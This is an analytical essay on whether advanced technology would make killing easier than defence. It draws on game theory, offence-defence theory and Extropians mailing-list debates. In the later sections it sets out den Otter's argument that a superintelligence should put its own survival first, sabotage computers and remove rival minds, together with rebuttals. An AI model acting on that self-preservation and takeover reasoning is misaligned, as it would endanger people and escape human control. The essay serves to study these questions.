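# Offence and defence after a technological singularity: whether killing becomes easier than protection, and what that does to cooperation

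## The question: can agents that want only to survive live side by side?

If future technology makes killing easier than protection, agents who care only about staying alive may have reason to destroy one another, even when none of them wants anything the others have. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of an aim, such as a person, a state, a machine or a human mind running on new hardware. The claim took its present shape in a mailing-list debate between 1998 and 2002, but the ideas behind it are older. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about what people who can kill each other should do about it, and since 1950 game theorists have had tools to make that argument exact.

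### What a singularity would change

A technological singularity is a period in which minds more capable than human ones drive technology forward so fast that life afterwards is hard to predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term this usual meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce such minds, and that they would then drive technology, including the design of still more capable minds at ever shorter intervals. They might arise from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

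On the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change, the programmer Hal Finney considered whether anyone can reason about life after a singularity if it is hard to predict. Finney (1998) pointed out that a butterfly understands nothing of human society and yet avoids people as it avoids other large animals. This serves it well, because some people do try to catch it. Humans might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond them, and the question of who can kill whom, and who has reason to, is about as simple as any of these. In the same discussion, Vinge said that his idea did not specify what the world afterwards would look like, and the economist Robin Hanson complained that this left too little to analyse. The complaint seems fair. An argument about killing has to rest on particular changes that a singularity might bring, and four of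 them matter most.

Longer life is one. Vinge thought that immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe permits, would become achievable, and this alters the arithmetic of danger. Suppose a neighbour has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing an agent in any given year. The agent's chance of surviving that neighbour is 98 per cent over twenty years, 37 per cent over a thousand, and about 1 in 22,000 over ten thousand. Now offer the agent an attack that removes the neighbour for good but carries a 5 per cent risk of its own death. With twenty years to live, that is a bad bargain. With a thousand, it is a very good one. (The sum assumes that the neighbour stays equally dangerous for ever. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, the total stays small however long the life.)

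It may also become possible to copy minds. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves. An agent with a copy stored elsewhere might survive the destruction of its body.

Self-replicating machines build copies of themselves out of the matter around them. Thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion, so an attacker could start with only a few, though a defender's machines can double too. A runaway swarm of such machines is usually called "grey goo". In *Re: IA vs. AI*, a participant in the mailing-list debate who signed as den Otter (1999) expected grey goo to cause many deaths but thought humanity could fight back with defensive swarms and small nuclear weapons.

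The last change is the speed of invention. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers, which would fit more than 2,700 years of thinking into one day. An agent that is harmless on Monday could have a new weapon by Tuesday. Its neighbours would know this could happen, so they would have to worry about what it may become as well as what it is.

### The survival-only agent

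A survival-only agent has one aim, to go on existing. It values wealth and the lives of others only as far as they help it survive. It is not cruel, and will leave a neighbour alone for ever if that gives it the best chance of living.

Wanting only to survive comes close to what den Otter recommended for everybody. In *Re: FAQ Additions* (1999), den Otter put personal survival above everything else, on the ground that a dead agent can't pursue any aim. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, den Otter's main opponent, read this as a claim about all goals and replied in *Re: IA vs. AI* (1999) that it was simply wrong. As a claim about all goals it does fail, because a parent who wants a child to live can sometimes achieve that by dying. Den Otter also conceded that survival was strictly an auxiliary goal, in the service of pleasure. The survival-only agent is therefore a simplification, and nobody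 has to believe that real minds would be like it. It is useful because it leaves out greed, hatred and pride, and so isolates the question of whether fear for one's life is enough to cause a war.

An agent that wants only to survive is easy to confuse with one that wants resources. In a message to the philosopher Max More, den Otter gave two reasons why a superintelligence would want fewer rivals: the rivals might have goals that include destroying it, and their existence would leave less for everyone. Only the first reason directly motivates a survival-only agent. Two resource-seekers with a galaxy each would still want each other's, while a survival-only agent in the same position would want to know whether its neighbour could reach it. Over billions of years the two kinds of agent become harder to tell apart, because staying alive that long takes energy.

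Den Otter added that a mind able to expand itself at will gets nothing from peers, so their value to it is zero, or negative once one counts the danger they pose. In More's view, even ultraintelligent beings would benefit from cooperation and exchange. This point has force even for an agent that cares only about its own survival, since a neighbour who warns it of an asteroid or helps it against a third party makes it safer. Den Otter's argument assumes that such a mind is self-sufficient, and the case for killing weakens if it is not.

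An agent that cares about some other people has more to lose. If it would survive a war that killed its family, the threat of retaliation can still deter it, whereas the same threat would not deter an agent that wants only to survive. Caring about others can also lead an agent to attack, as when someone strikes first to protect a child.

An agent that counts its copies as itself is much harder to kill. If it keeps copies at ten distant sites, and an attacker has an independent one-in-two chance of destroying each, the agent dies about one time in a thousand. Den Otter would not have felt safer with such copies, at least before being uploaded into a machine, on the grounds that the true "I" requires continuity and a scanned duplicate is somebody else. On that view, an agent that copies itself for safety creates another agent that wants only its own survival. When den Otter proposed running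 test copies and then deleting them, Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind.

### An old question: Hobbes and Hart

Apart from the technology, much of this is already in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes held that people are roughly equal in the way that matters, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others. Where no common power keeps order, this equality leads to rivalry and then to distrust, which he called diffidence. In his view, the reasonable response to distrust is "anticipation", which means mastering everyone one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous.

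Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (distrust of others) for safety, and glory for reputation. A survival-only agent cares nothing for glory and wants gain only as a means, so nearly all its quarrels would have to come from diffidence. Hobbes also supposed that some people enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires, which forces modest people to expand as well. A world of survival-only agents contains no such people, though its inhabitants may not know that. Summaries tend to leave out his conclusion that everyone has reason to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and to give up the right to attack when others will do the same. If others refuse, nobody has reason to disarm alone.

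Three centuries later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also started from the aim of survival and derived rules from it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that rules against killing are basic to every legal system because people are vulnerable and sometimes attack each other. He had argued earlier, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), that a rule against violence would lose its point if people were no longer vulnerable, for example if they had shells like giant land crabs and could extract their food from the air.

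Hart's other condition was approximate equality. Nobody can dominate everyone else alone for long, since "even the strongest must sleep", so everyone benefits from a system of mutual restraint. But Hart thought that if some people were immensely stronger than others and didn't need rest, they might gain much by aggression and little by compromise.

Hobbes saw the fact that anyone can kill anyone as a source of fear, while Hart saw it as a reason for rules. Hart also thought it folly to obey the rules if no organisation restrained those who would exploit them. He added that rules against killing make sense only under certain conditions. Well-armoured agents do not need them, and an agent far stronger than the rest has no reason to accept them. A singularity could produce either kind of agent. It could also keep agents equal and make all of them easier to kill. Hart touched on that case when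 he wondered whether atomic weapons "when available to all" would even out the power of states and bring international law closer to criminal law, but he left the question open.

### Two games

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It may still leave every agent miserable. The general concept comes from papers that John Nash published in 1950 and 1951. *The Nash Equilibrium* describes how he proved that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium, though players may have to choose at random.

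In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in early 1950, and the story about prisoners to the mathematician Albert Tucker.

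The Stag Hunt goes back to a remark of Rousseau's about hunters. Two of them can catch a deer together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave both games numbers, where higher is better:

| What happens | Payoff to the first agent: Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoff to the first agent: Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1 | 0 |
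| Only the second cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 1 if the other defects). In the Stag Hunt, the best choice depends on the other hunter. Hunting deer together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. On these numbers, a hunter should go for the deer only if the probability that the other will do so is above three-quarters, so even odds are not enough.

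A change in equipment can alter whether agents cooperate, even if their characters and goals stay the same. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowing boat who want to reach a hot dinner across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone goes in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does. This makes their situation a Stag Hunt. A singularity would also change the equipment agents have.

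For agents that want only to survive, the payoff is the chance of staying alive, and to defect is to attack. Suppose that attacking is the better reply to an attacker. The game then depends on the better reply to a neighbour who holds back. If killing that neighbour still makes an agent safer, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance is useless because each would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. If killing makes the agent less safe, perhaps because attacks go wrong or the neighbour is useful, they are in a Stag Hunt, and good evidence of peaceful intentions may be enough to keep the peace. A survival-only agent gains nothing by killing a neighbour certain to hold back for ever, unless that neighbour is using up something the agent needs to stay alive. Apart from such competition for resources, the Prisoner's Dilemma arises because a neighbour who holds back now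 might attack later.

Scholars disagree over which game best models Hobbes's state of nature. John Rawls and David Gauthier saw it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, preferred the assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object to both. They argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out fear, since its players would attack even without it, and that the assurance game cannot show that war must come, because peace is one of its equilibria. In their own model, war results from people's uncertainty about how much others care about relative standing. Agents that want only to survive do not care about standing, so that derivation does not apply to them without modification. The objection to the assurance game still applies, because fear in that game makes war possible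 but not inevitable.

Repetition can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that agents either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then never again. Two such conditional cooperators expect 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets one gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is constant defection, which gives each agent 5. An agent should cooperate only if it puts the chance of meeting a cooperator above two-thirds. This reasoning assumes that the victim survives to punish the defector in the next round. If the defector kills the victim, punishment can come only from retaliation the victim prepared in advance or from somebody else.

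To assess the conditional argument, we therefore need to know whether attack is easier than defence once technology has matured and, if so, whether that makes cooperation fail. Attack being easier would not by itself show that cooperation fails. In Hobbes's state of nature, people can all kill each other and still have reason to seek peace. Whether they get it depends on how much safer striking first makes the attacker, whether the victim can retaliate, and what the survivors do next. We also need a way to measure "easier" before we can say whether attack is easier than defence.

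## What it means for attack to be easier than defence

Under the usual definition, which the political scientist Robert Jervis gave in 1978, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis was mainly concerned with states that are content with what they have but can't be sure that their neighbours are. These states face what he called the security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to make itself safer tends to make the others less safe. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only a little less safe, but when offence has the advantage, attacking may be the best way for a state to protect what it has.

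Jervis separated two questions. The first is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on offensive forces. The second is whether, with the forces they already have, the two sides do better to strike first or wait to be attacked. Most later writers, including Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use "offence-defence balance" only for the first question and treat the second separately, as first-strike advantage.

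### From a cost ratio to a chance of winning

In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has deployed $1 million worth of forces and the attacker needs $3 million worth to beat them, the balance is 3:1 and defence-dominant, meaning that attacking costs more than defending. Sean Lynn-Jones had used a similar ratio in 1995 without tying it to what the defender had deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that his version implies the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that if $3 million is just enough against $1 million, $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. They also object that both definitions assume an attacker who spends enough is certain to win, whereas real attacks can fail through bad luck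 or only partly succeed.

They start instead from a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources of attacker and defender into each side's chance of winning. Their very general version takes what each side invests, in money, military capability or welfare given up, and returns the degree of success that the attacker can expect. Success might be the area of land captured, the value of that land, or a plain yes or no. An agent that cares only about survival would naturally use more unusual measures, counting success as the target's death and investment as the reduction in its own chance of living. A weapon that costs little money can still greatly reduce that chance.

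A simple contest success function shows how the parts fit together:

attacker's chance = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + (bD)ᵐ)

Here A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. The number b is the defender's advantage: each dollar of defence counts for as much as b dollars of attack. The exponent m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in resources raises the chance of winning a fight. Suppose that both sides spend the same and b is 2. If m is 1, the attacker's chance is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. If m is 3, it is 1/(1 + 8), or one in nine. Other levels of spending, with b still at 2, give these chances:

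| Attacker's spending for each dollar of defence | Attacker's chance, m = 1 | Attacker's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20% | 1.5% |
| $1 | 33% | 11% |
| $2 | 50% | 50% |
| $4 | 67% | 89% |
| $10 | 83% | 99% |

An attacker who spends twice as much as the defender has an even chance whatever the value of m, so b is simply the cost ratio for even odds. Decisiveness determines what happens on either side of that point. When m is very high, almost any edge wins, and the contest comes close to the one Lynn-Jones assumed. When m is low, even a tenfold advantage in spending leaves plenty of room for an upset. (How this affects stability among several agents is a further question.)

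Garfinkel and Dafoe use such a function either to find the ratio of attacker to defender spending that gives a chosen chance of success, or to find the chance of success that a given ratio produces. The chance of success that the attacker wants can determine which side seems to have the advantage. Suppose b is 1/2, so that a dollar of attack counts double. The attacker then needs to spend only half as much as the defender for an even chance of success, and most people would call the situation offence-dominant. But if m is 1, a 90 per cent chance requires four and a half times the defender's spending. An attacker who needs to be nearly certain, perhaps because a surviving victim would retaliate, would call the same situation defence-dominant.

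The defender has the same problem. With b at 2 and m at 1, a defender who wants to hold the attacker to a 1 per cent chance of success must spend almost fifty times as much as the attacker. With m at 3, the defender needs to spend only 2.3 times as much. Even a 1 per cent chance may be too high for a long-lived agent that will face many attempts. A claim that defence wins is therefore incomplete without the odds it refers to and the number of attempts.

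The formula is a simplified teaching device. It depends only on the ratio of A to D, so doubling both budgets doesn't change the result. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and cyberattack, the combined size of the budgets matters too.

The ratio of costs is also separate from which side has more to spend. Defence has a clear advantage in the table, but a defender outspent ten to one still loses 83 or 99 per cent of the time. If instead a dollar of attack counts for ten dollars of defence, but the attacker can afford only a hundredth of what the defender spends, the attacker's chance of winning with m at 1 is about 9 per cent. Weak agents can therefore be fairly safe in an offence-dominant world if their enemies are weaker still.

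### Killing and conquest

Jervis's definition and Glaser and Kaufmann's are both about armies and territory. An attacker has to reach a place, beat its defenders and stay there to conquer it, but may not need to do any of this to kill the people in it.

Nuclear weapons make killing easy and conquest hard. Jervis accepted that there is no defence against them, but he called this a triumph of deterrence (preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to suffer for it) and not of offence. He argued that for a state that wants to keep its land, the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage. In the late 1970s the United States was spending less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and it did not need to respond quickly to an increase in Soviet forces unless the increase would let the Soviet Union disarm it. Whether attack is easier also depends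 on the outcome being measured. An attacker's chance of governing a well-armed nuclear state's capital a year later is close to zero, however much it spends, but its chance of killing most of the people there is close to one.

For an agent that cares only about survival, only killing matters directly. Conquest can threaten it indirectly, because a conqueror can later kill its captives or take the energy that keeps them running. But conquerors often want the conquered alive because they are useful. Such an agent could therefore be safer in a world where conquest is easy than in one where no invader can cross a border but missiles can reach everyone.

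For the same reason, military history is a poor guide to whether killing will be easy. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker on land needs three times the defender's strength. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, applies the rule to the whole invading force. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply it only to the point of breakthrough, which is a weaker requirement because an army that is no larger overall can mass its troops in one place. Both versions concern soldiers advancing against soldiers behind cover. Most of the advantages Jervis listed for the defender also depend on troops advancing: they cross open ground, their supply lines lengthen, and they must leave garrisons behind, which a missile strike doesn't require. Defenders of lives may have advantages of their own, but the history of sieges and trenches is not evidence for them.

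### Cheap attack, first strikes and deterrence

An attack can be easy without giving any advantage to the side that goes first. Suppose two sides each have a hundred missiles in underground silos, and a single warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a side that fires all of them destroys about fifty enemy missiles and has none left, while its victim still has fifty. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire fifty missiles, aim five warheads at every silo, and expect about three enemy missiles to survive, while keeping fifty of its own. Killing is equally possible in both cases, since each side can wreck the other's cities whenever it likes, but a first strike comes near to disarming the victim only when each missile carries ten warheads. Jervis worried about multi-warhead missiles for this reason. Even so, the three surviving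 missiles carry thirty warheads, and an attacker that cares only about its own survival might not accept that risk.

Moving first can also be valuable when attack is expensive. Jervis argued that before 1914 both sides thought whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead. A surprise attack can be worthwhile for this reason even if a prepared defender would win every later battle while spending a third as much as the attacker.

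Protection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, while deterrence lowers the chance that anyone launches one. A contest success function accounts only for protection, so it can give a probability of success close to one for an attack on a city that nobody has attacked in eighty years. The difference matters when an attacker is mad, mistaken or already dying, because a threat of revenge does not deter such an attacker but a wall or a shield still works.

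### Whether others can tell a shield from a sword

Jervis's other variable was whether observers can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and it gets a warning when a neighbour starts to buy the other kind of weapon. Combining this with the question of which side has the advantage gave him four possible worlds:

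| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell defensive from offensive preparations | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and a crisis pushes everyone to strike first. | States still alarm one another, but each gains more safety from its own arms than its neighbours lose. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| Observers can tell defensive from offensive preparations | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and they get warning of an attack. Aggression may still pay. | The safest world. Peaceful states need only defences, and aggressors give themselves away. |

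Trenches and machine guns could have put Europe in the safest of these worlds before 1914, but its leaders believed that attack had the advantage and behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports the political scientist Shiping Tang's distinction between the real balance, which may affect who wins a war, and beliefs about the balance, which affect who starts one.

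Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones helps less as the advantage of offence grows. Jervis conceded that if defence costs too much, even a peaceful state will buy offensive weapons, and may use them rather than wait to lose. A neighbour who sees those weapons then learns little about the owner's intentions, because peaceful and aggressive states buy the same ones.

Some analysts doubt that the distinction exists. Blagden describes the argument of the political scientist Keir Lieber, who disputes the common view that mobility favours attackers and firepower favours defenders. Both sides need mobility, attackers to break through and exploit the gap, and defenders to reinforce the place under threat. Both also need firepower, defenders to slow an advance, and attackers to break the line before help arrives. Even a fixed fort frees troops to attack somewhere else. Jervis himself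 accepted that many weapons fit neither category, though he thought a state that relied mainly on forts and fixed guns would not seem very threatening.

Under deterrence, peace rests on each side's ability to destroy the other. A shield over one side's cities is therefore provocative, even though it is defensive, because that side could then attack without fear of retaliation. An agent that cares only about its own survival has good reason to want such a shield, which would threaten its neighbours.

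### Four hard cases

A castle fits the old definition well. An enemy has to get through the wall or starve out the people inside to kill them, so killing them takes about as much effort as conquering them. A prepared garrison can hold off a larger force, and an attacker who moves first gains little unless the gates are open. But a rich enough king could take most castles, and old walls that had resisted armies for generations gave little protection once heavy guns spread at the end of the fifteenth century. A castle on a frontier can also shelter raiders, so its neighbours may consider it less defensive than its owner does.

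A submarine with nuclear missiles can kill millions of people, but it can't block an attack or occupy territory. Its value comes from being hard to find, because an enemy who strikes first will probably miss it and suffer retaliation. Killing is easy in this case, but striking first brings little advantage. Jervis saw these submarines as weapons of retaliation because their missiles were no use against other submarines and too inaccurate to hit most military targets. The missiles have become far more accurate since, so that reasoning is weaker now. A state that relies on such submarines should be alarmed by a good method of finding them, even if the method, like sonar, is not itself a weapon.

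It is harder to say whether an engineered germ favours offence or defence. It copies itself, so releasing it might cost about the same whether it killed a thousand people or a billion, while a defender may have to protect every one of them. This would give offence a large advantage, except that masks, filters and isolation can be cheap, and the attacker has to survive its own weapon. A biological attacker would want a vaccine first, and vaccinating its whole population would look like preparation for an attack as well as for defence. A machine would not need a vaccine, so the balance depends on who is fighting as much as on the germ. Striking first would bring safety only if the germ worked faster than the victims could retaliate. Deterrence is weak if the victims can't tell who released it. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the contest between biological weapons and biosecurity would change as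 spending on both grows, and leave the question open.

For software flaws, Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the argument that attackers need only one success, and the second that they must get through every defence. Both can be true because they apply to different layouts. If a system has ten separate doors and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of opening each, the attacker gets in about 65 per cent of the time. If the ten doors are one behind another and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance at each, the attacker gets in about 35 per cent of the time. The layout can matter more than the quality of any lock, and the defender usually chooses the layout.

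A flaw is also most useful to an attacker before the defender knows about it, which is a reason to use it early. But striking first would rarely keep the attacker alive, since breaking into a network does not normally remove the victim's ability to retaliate. Most such attacks kill nobody, and Lohn notes that many analysts regard their effects so far as small and reversible. An attack could be far more serious for a mind that runs on a computer, because a flaw in the machine could let an intruder erase that mind. Watching a neighbour's research would reveal little about the neighbour's intentions, because people look for flaws in the same way whether they want to repair them or use them.

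### Is there a balance to measure?

These cases give some support to those who think the whole idea is muddled. Blagden reports that critics have called the cost ratio plausible in the abstract but impossible to measure, and that some prefer countable measures, such as attackers killed per defender or per unit of land taken. Cost is also hard to measure in cyber conflict, where Lohn mentions estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn also lists several outcomes that people mean by the balance in cyber conflict: how much each side spends, how much damage attackers do, how far a weak state can coerce a strong one, and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. One technology could favour attackers on some of these and defenders on others, so Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

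Lieber makes the stronger objection that the balance of technology did not push Prussia into the wars of 1864 to 1871, or Germany into war in 1914 and 1939. In his reading, their leaders attacked to improve their position against rivals, and used whatever weapons the period offered.

Blagden takes a position between the two camps, arguing that it "would be absurd" to deny that the relative ease of attack affects decisions about war, but that this ease can be judged only for particular people in a particular place. The German army crossed into France in 1940 but could not cross the Channel. American equipment suited to central Europe was less useful in the jungles of Vietnam. On this view, the relative ease of attack affects whether those who already have a reason to fight decide that attacking is worthwhile, but it does not create the desire to fight.

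That seems right for states with ambitions, but it fits agents that only want to survive less well. Their quarrels come mostly from fear, and how dangerous a neighbour is depends partly on the balance between offence and defence. When killing is easier, it therefore adds to their motive for attacking as well as their opportunity. We can't tell from Lieber's three cases whether this would be enough to start a war, because the attackers in all of them wanted more than survival.

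There is no single offence-defence balance, so any claim about it needs to be specific. Garfinkel and Dafoe say it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than "the" balance, because each one belongs to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. In the conditional argument, the objective is to kill the target, including any copies it counts as itself. The actors are agents with a given technology and budget. The attacker chooses the form of conflict, which makes the balance easier to assess because nobody has to average missiles, germs and software flaws into one figure. Since the attacker can use whichever method works best, an agent is safe only if it can defend against all of them.

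Specifying a balance in this way does not measure it. Lohn recommends asking how a technology shifts the balance, which is often easier than saying where the balance lies. But the conditional argument depends on where it lies, because defence could improve for centuries and still be behind. No one can count the casualties of weapons that don't yet exist, so any estimate has to come from the physics and probable cost of particular weapons and defences. Such estimates will be rough. They would be useless if one side's advantage were a factor of 1.5, but if it were a factor of a thousand, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would still show which side had the advantage.

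## The argument for killing first

The case for killing first began as an argument about sharing, in August 1998, when a member of the Extropians list asked why the first transhumans, people enhanced far beyond present human limits, would let anybody else join them. Another member answered that wealth seems to spread, and that today's poor are richer than the royalty of the past. Den Otter thought this case was different, because businessmen need people to make and buy their products and dictators need subjects to keep the country running, but a superintelligence would need nobody and would have no rational reason to share its power.

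By March 2000 den Otter had extended this into a reason for such a mind to destroy its rivals. The argument is scattered over many posts, but its parts fit together like this:

1. An agent should put its own survival before everything else.
2. An agent cannot control other powerful minds, so they are a threat to it.
3. A superintelligence can do everything for itself, so other minds are worth nothing to it.
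4. Whoever becomes superintelligent first, even by a little, can defeat everyone else.
5. The first superintelligence should therefore remove its rivals as soon as it can do so safely.

Den Otter presented this as the rational course but didn't claim every superintelligence would follow it. Den Otter put the chance that some would want to help others at roughly a third, and denied planning to stop anyone.

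Yudkowsky objected to putting survival first. He said, in a passage den Otter quoted, that by this philosophy Newton should have given up physics for alchemy or theology, which people then considered the most likely ways to achieve immortality. Den Otter replied that the philosophy was meant for an age in which science could actually save people. Yudkowsky also asked why a mind that rejected altruism as a leftover of evolution would keep the equally arbitrary urge to eliminate competitors. That is a good reason to doubt that superintelligences would think like den Otter. But we have assumed an agent that wants only to survive, so only the other premises are in dispute here.

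### Other minds as a threat

Den Otter argued that survival requires control over one's surroundings, and that other intelligent beings by definition reduce that control. A mind should therefore study them and rank them by the threats and benefits they bring. Den Otter made exceptions only for beings certain to remain insignificant and beings who are completely and permanently like-minded.

A year earlier, den Otter had called any superintelligence other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because it is completely unpredictable from a human point of view. This reason applies when a human faces a far greater mind, but it is much weaker between equals. Den Otter later wrote that an upload, a human mind copied into a computer, could outsmart other uploads, or understand them and make deals with them.

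Yudkowsky replied that minds running inside a secure computer could not threaten whoever ran it, so killing them as a precaution would be like an operating system shutting down all its programs because it did not trust them. Den Otter accepted this for minds inside the machine, but asked about minds outside it, such as aliens from distant galaxies or uploads who had become superintelligent independently. The argument for killing first concerns these outside minds, and an agent can't rule out being attacked by them. But the risk may be tiny, and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of death would hardly justify a war.

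### What a neighbour is worth

Den Otter could think of two things that other minds might offer a superintelligence, entertainment and extra computing power for problems that threatened it, such as the end of the universe. Neither seemed worth the danger, because such a mind could entertain itself and add computing power as needed, even by turning the whole known universe into a computer. Den Otter thought the need for company was typical of social apes and would no longer apply.

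More doubted that each superintelligence would do everything alone. He expected the division of labour to continue, and thought some superintelligences would help humans upgrade in order to have more minds with different points of view. He also pointed out that rich oil companies were building hospitals in central Africa. Den Otter answered that companies still depend on other people and so must care about public relations, whereas a superintelligence could give specialised tasks to different parts of itself.

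The answer about hospitals seems right, because we can learn little about independent agents from the behaviour of dependent ones. The answer about specialisation is weaker, because a part clever enough to replace an independent scientist may also be clever enough to have its own aims. The agent could then face a rival inside itself instead of next door.

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) made a broader case against self-sufficiency. He argued that the worldwide division of labour made humans rich, and that people will probably not give it up for a long time. In a mailing-list version of the essay, he accepted that autarky, or life without outside trade, is physically possible. Better technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it does the same for connected groups, which Hanson noted remain far ahead.

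An agent that wants only to live doesn't mind being poor unless poverty makes it weaker than its enemies. Hanson's point therefore weakens den Otter's case most before any killing starts, because a mind that cuts itself off will probably fall behind those that trade and be unable to destroy them. The last mind left would have no rivals to fall behind, but it might still need help against dangers that are not minds, so More's objection would still partly apply.

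Den Otter accepted that nobody could become superintelligent alone, and in September 1998 proposed a "Singularity Club" whose members would work together, keep a close eye on one another and all upload at the same time, after which "all bets are off". Under this plan, members would be valuable to one another only until they became self-sufficient, and knowing this in advance would make it harder for them to cooperate.

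### How much a head start is worth

Den Otter held that even the slightest head start could be decisive. A superintelligence would think faster than everyone else, so it could strike before they organised resistance or became superintelligent themselves. It might sabotage most of the world's computers, including its competitors', and use the confusion to extend its lead. Only rivals who were seconds or minutes behind, or had vastly better technology, would have a chance.

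Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, disputed nearly every step. He predicted that the first superintelligence would think more slowly than the best humans, because people would build it as soon as they knew how, without waiting for computers that could run it fast. Some people already think faster than others, and he saw no sign that this was enough to make total conquest possible. An attempt at world conquest, he argued, would also unite billions of minds against the attacker, at a time when many inventions were new and their military uses untested. He did not see how leaving other minds alive could be as dangerous as that. He also thought sabotaging computers would weaken the superintelligence itself, whose power would probably come from using them better than anyone else.

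He also suggested that a mind as powerful as den Otter imagined could make itself safe by hindering other people's research. In a reply that McCluskey quoted, den Otter said that a leader with rivals close behind would not have time for gentle methods, and that "It's much easier to destroy than to subdue". McCluskey answered that sabotaging a few key pieces of equipment in research laboratories should be no harder than destroying much of civilisation. If the leader really thought thousands of times faster than its rivals, it is unclear how they would catch up even if it left them alone.

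That question is a serious problem for den Otter's argument. A leader far enough ahead to kill safely may not need to, and attacking with only a small lead is dangerous. The argument works best when the lead is large now but will later shrink. Suppose that capability doubles every month and the leader is ten months ahead. The leader is then about a thousand times as capable as its nearest rival, and remains so as long as both keep doubling. But if physics sets a ceiling on capability, the leader reaches it first and the rival catches up ten months later. A leader that expects this has a reason to launch a preventive attack while it is still much stronger.

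Nobody on the list could say how fast the first superintelligence would pull ahead. McCluskey cited the weakness of computers at Go as one of his examples, but they have since beaten the best human players. He also expected people to build a variety of AIs before any of them controlled external tools as powerful as den Otter imagined, and that prediction has held up better. Hanson found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small laboratory might take over the world. A correspondent thought the smallest group able to do so suddenly would be a very large laboratory or a small country, and Hanson agreed that this was fair.

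Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that was about to suddenly dominate most industries, and asked what could convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need to be doing something on the scale of the invention of brains.

Den Otter also assumed that one large mind would beat many small ones, writing in October 1998 that tiny posthumans would stand no chance against a "Jupiter brain", a computer with the mass of a planet. Hanson replied that the fair comparison is between forces of equal cost, which would match the Jupiter brain against about 10³⁰ posthumans weighing a gram each. Den Otter said that the posthumans would have to cooperate flawlessly, while the Jupiter brain could decide alone and could lose half its mass to nuclear attack and survive with its personality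 intact.

Hanson thought this sounded like an argument for central economic planning, which had lately gone out of favour. He also said that atomic bombs had led armies to spread out, and that redundancy seems as easy for small creatures as for large ones. Emmanuel Charpentier added that many minds have the advantage of many points of view, which no single mind can have. Den Otter therefore can't assume that the lone mind would win because of its size or unity, though these objections don't show that the small minds would win either. For his argument to hold, disagreement among the lone mind's enemies would have to hurt them enough to outweigh their other advantages.

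### If everyone reasons this way

Yudkowsky also attacked the argument as a whole by asking what happens if everybody accepts it. If only one human can ever become superintelligent, people will sabotage one another's efforts. In March 1999 he called this situation "a snake-pit". He thought nobody could have more than a one in a hundred chance of being that human.

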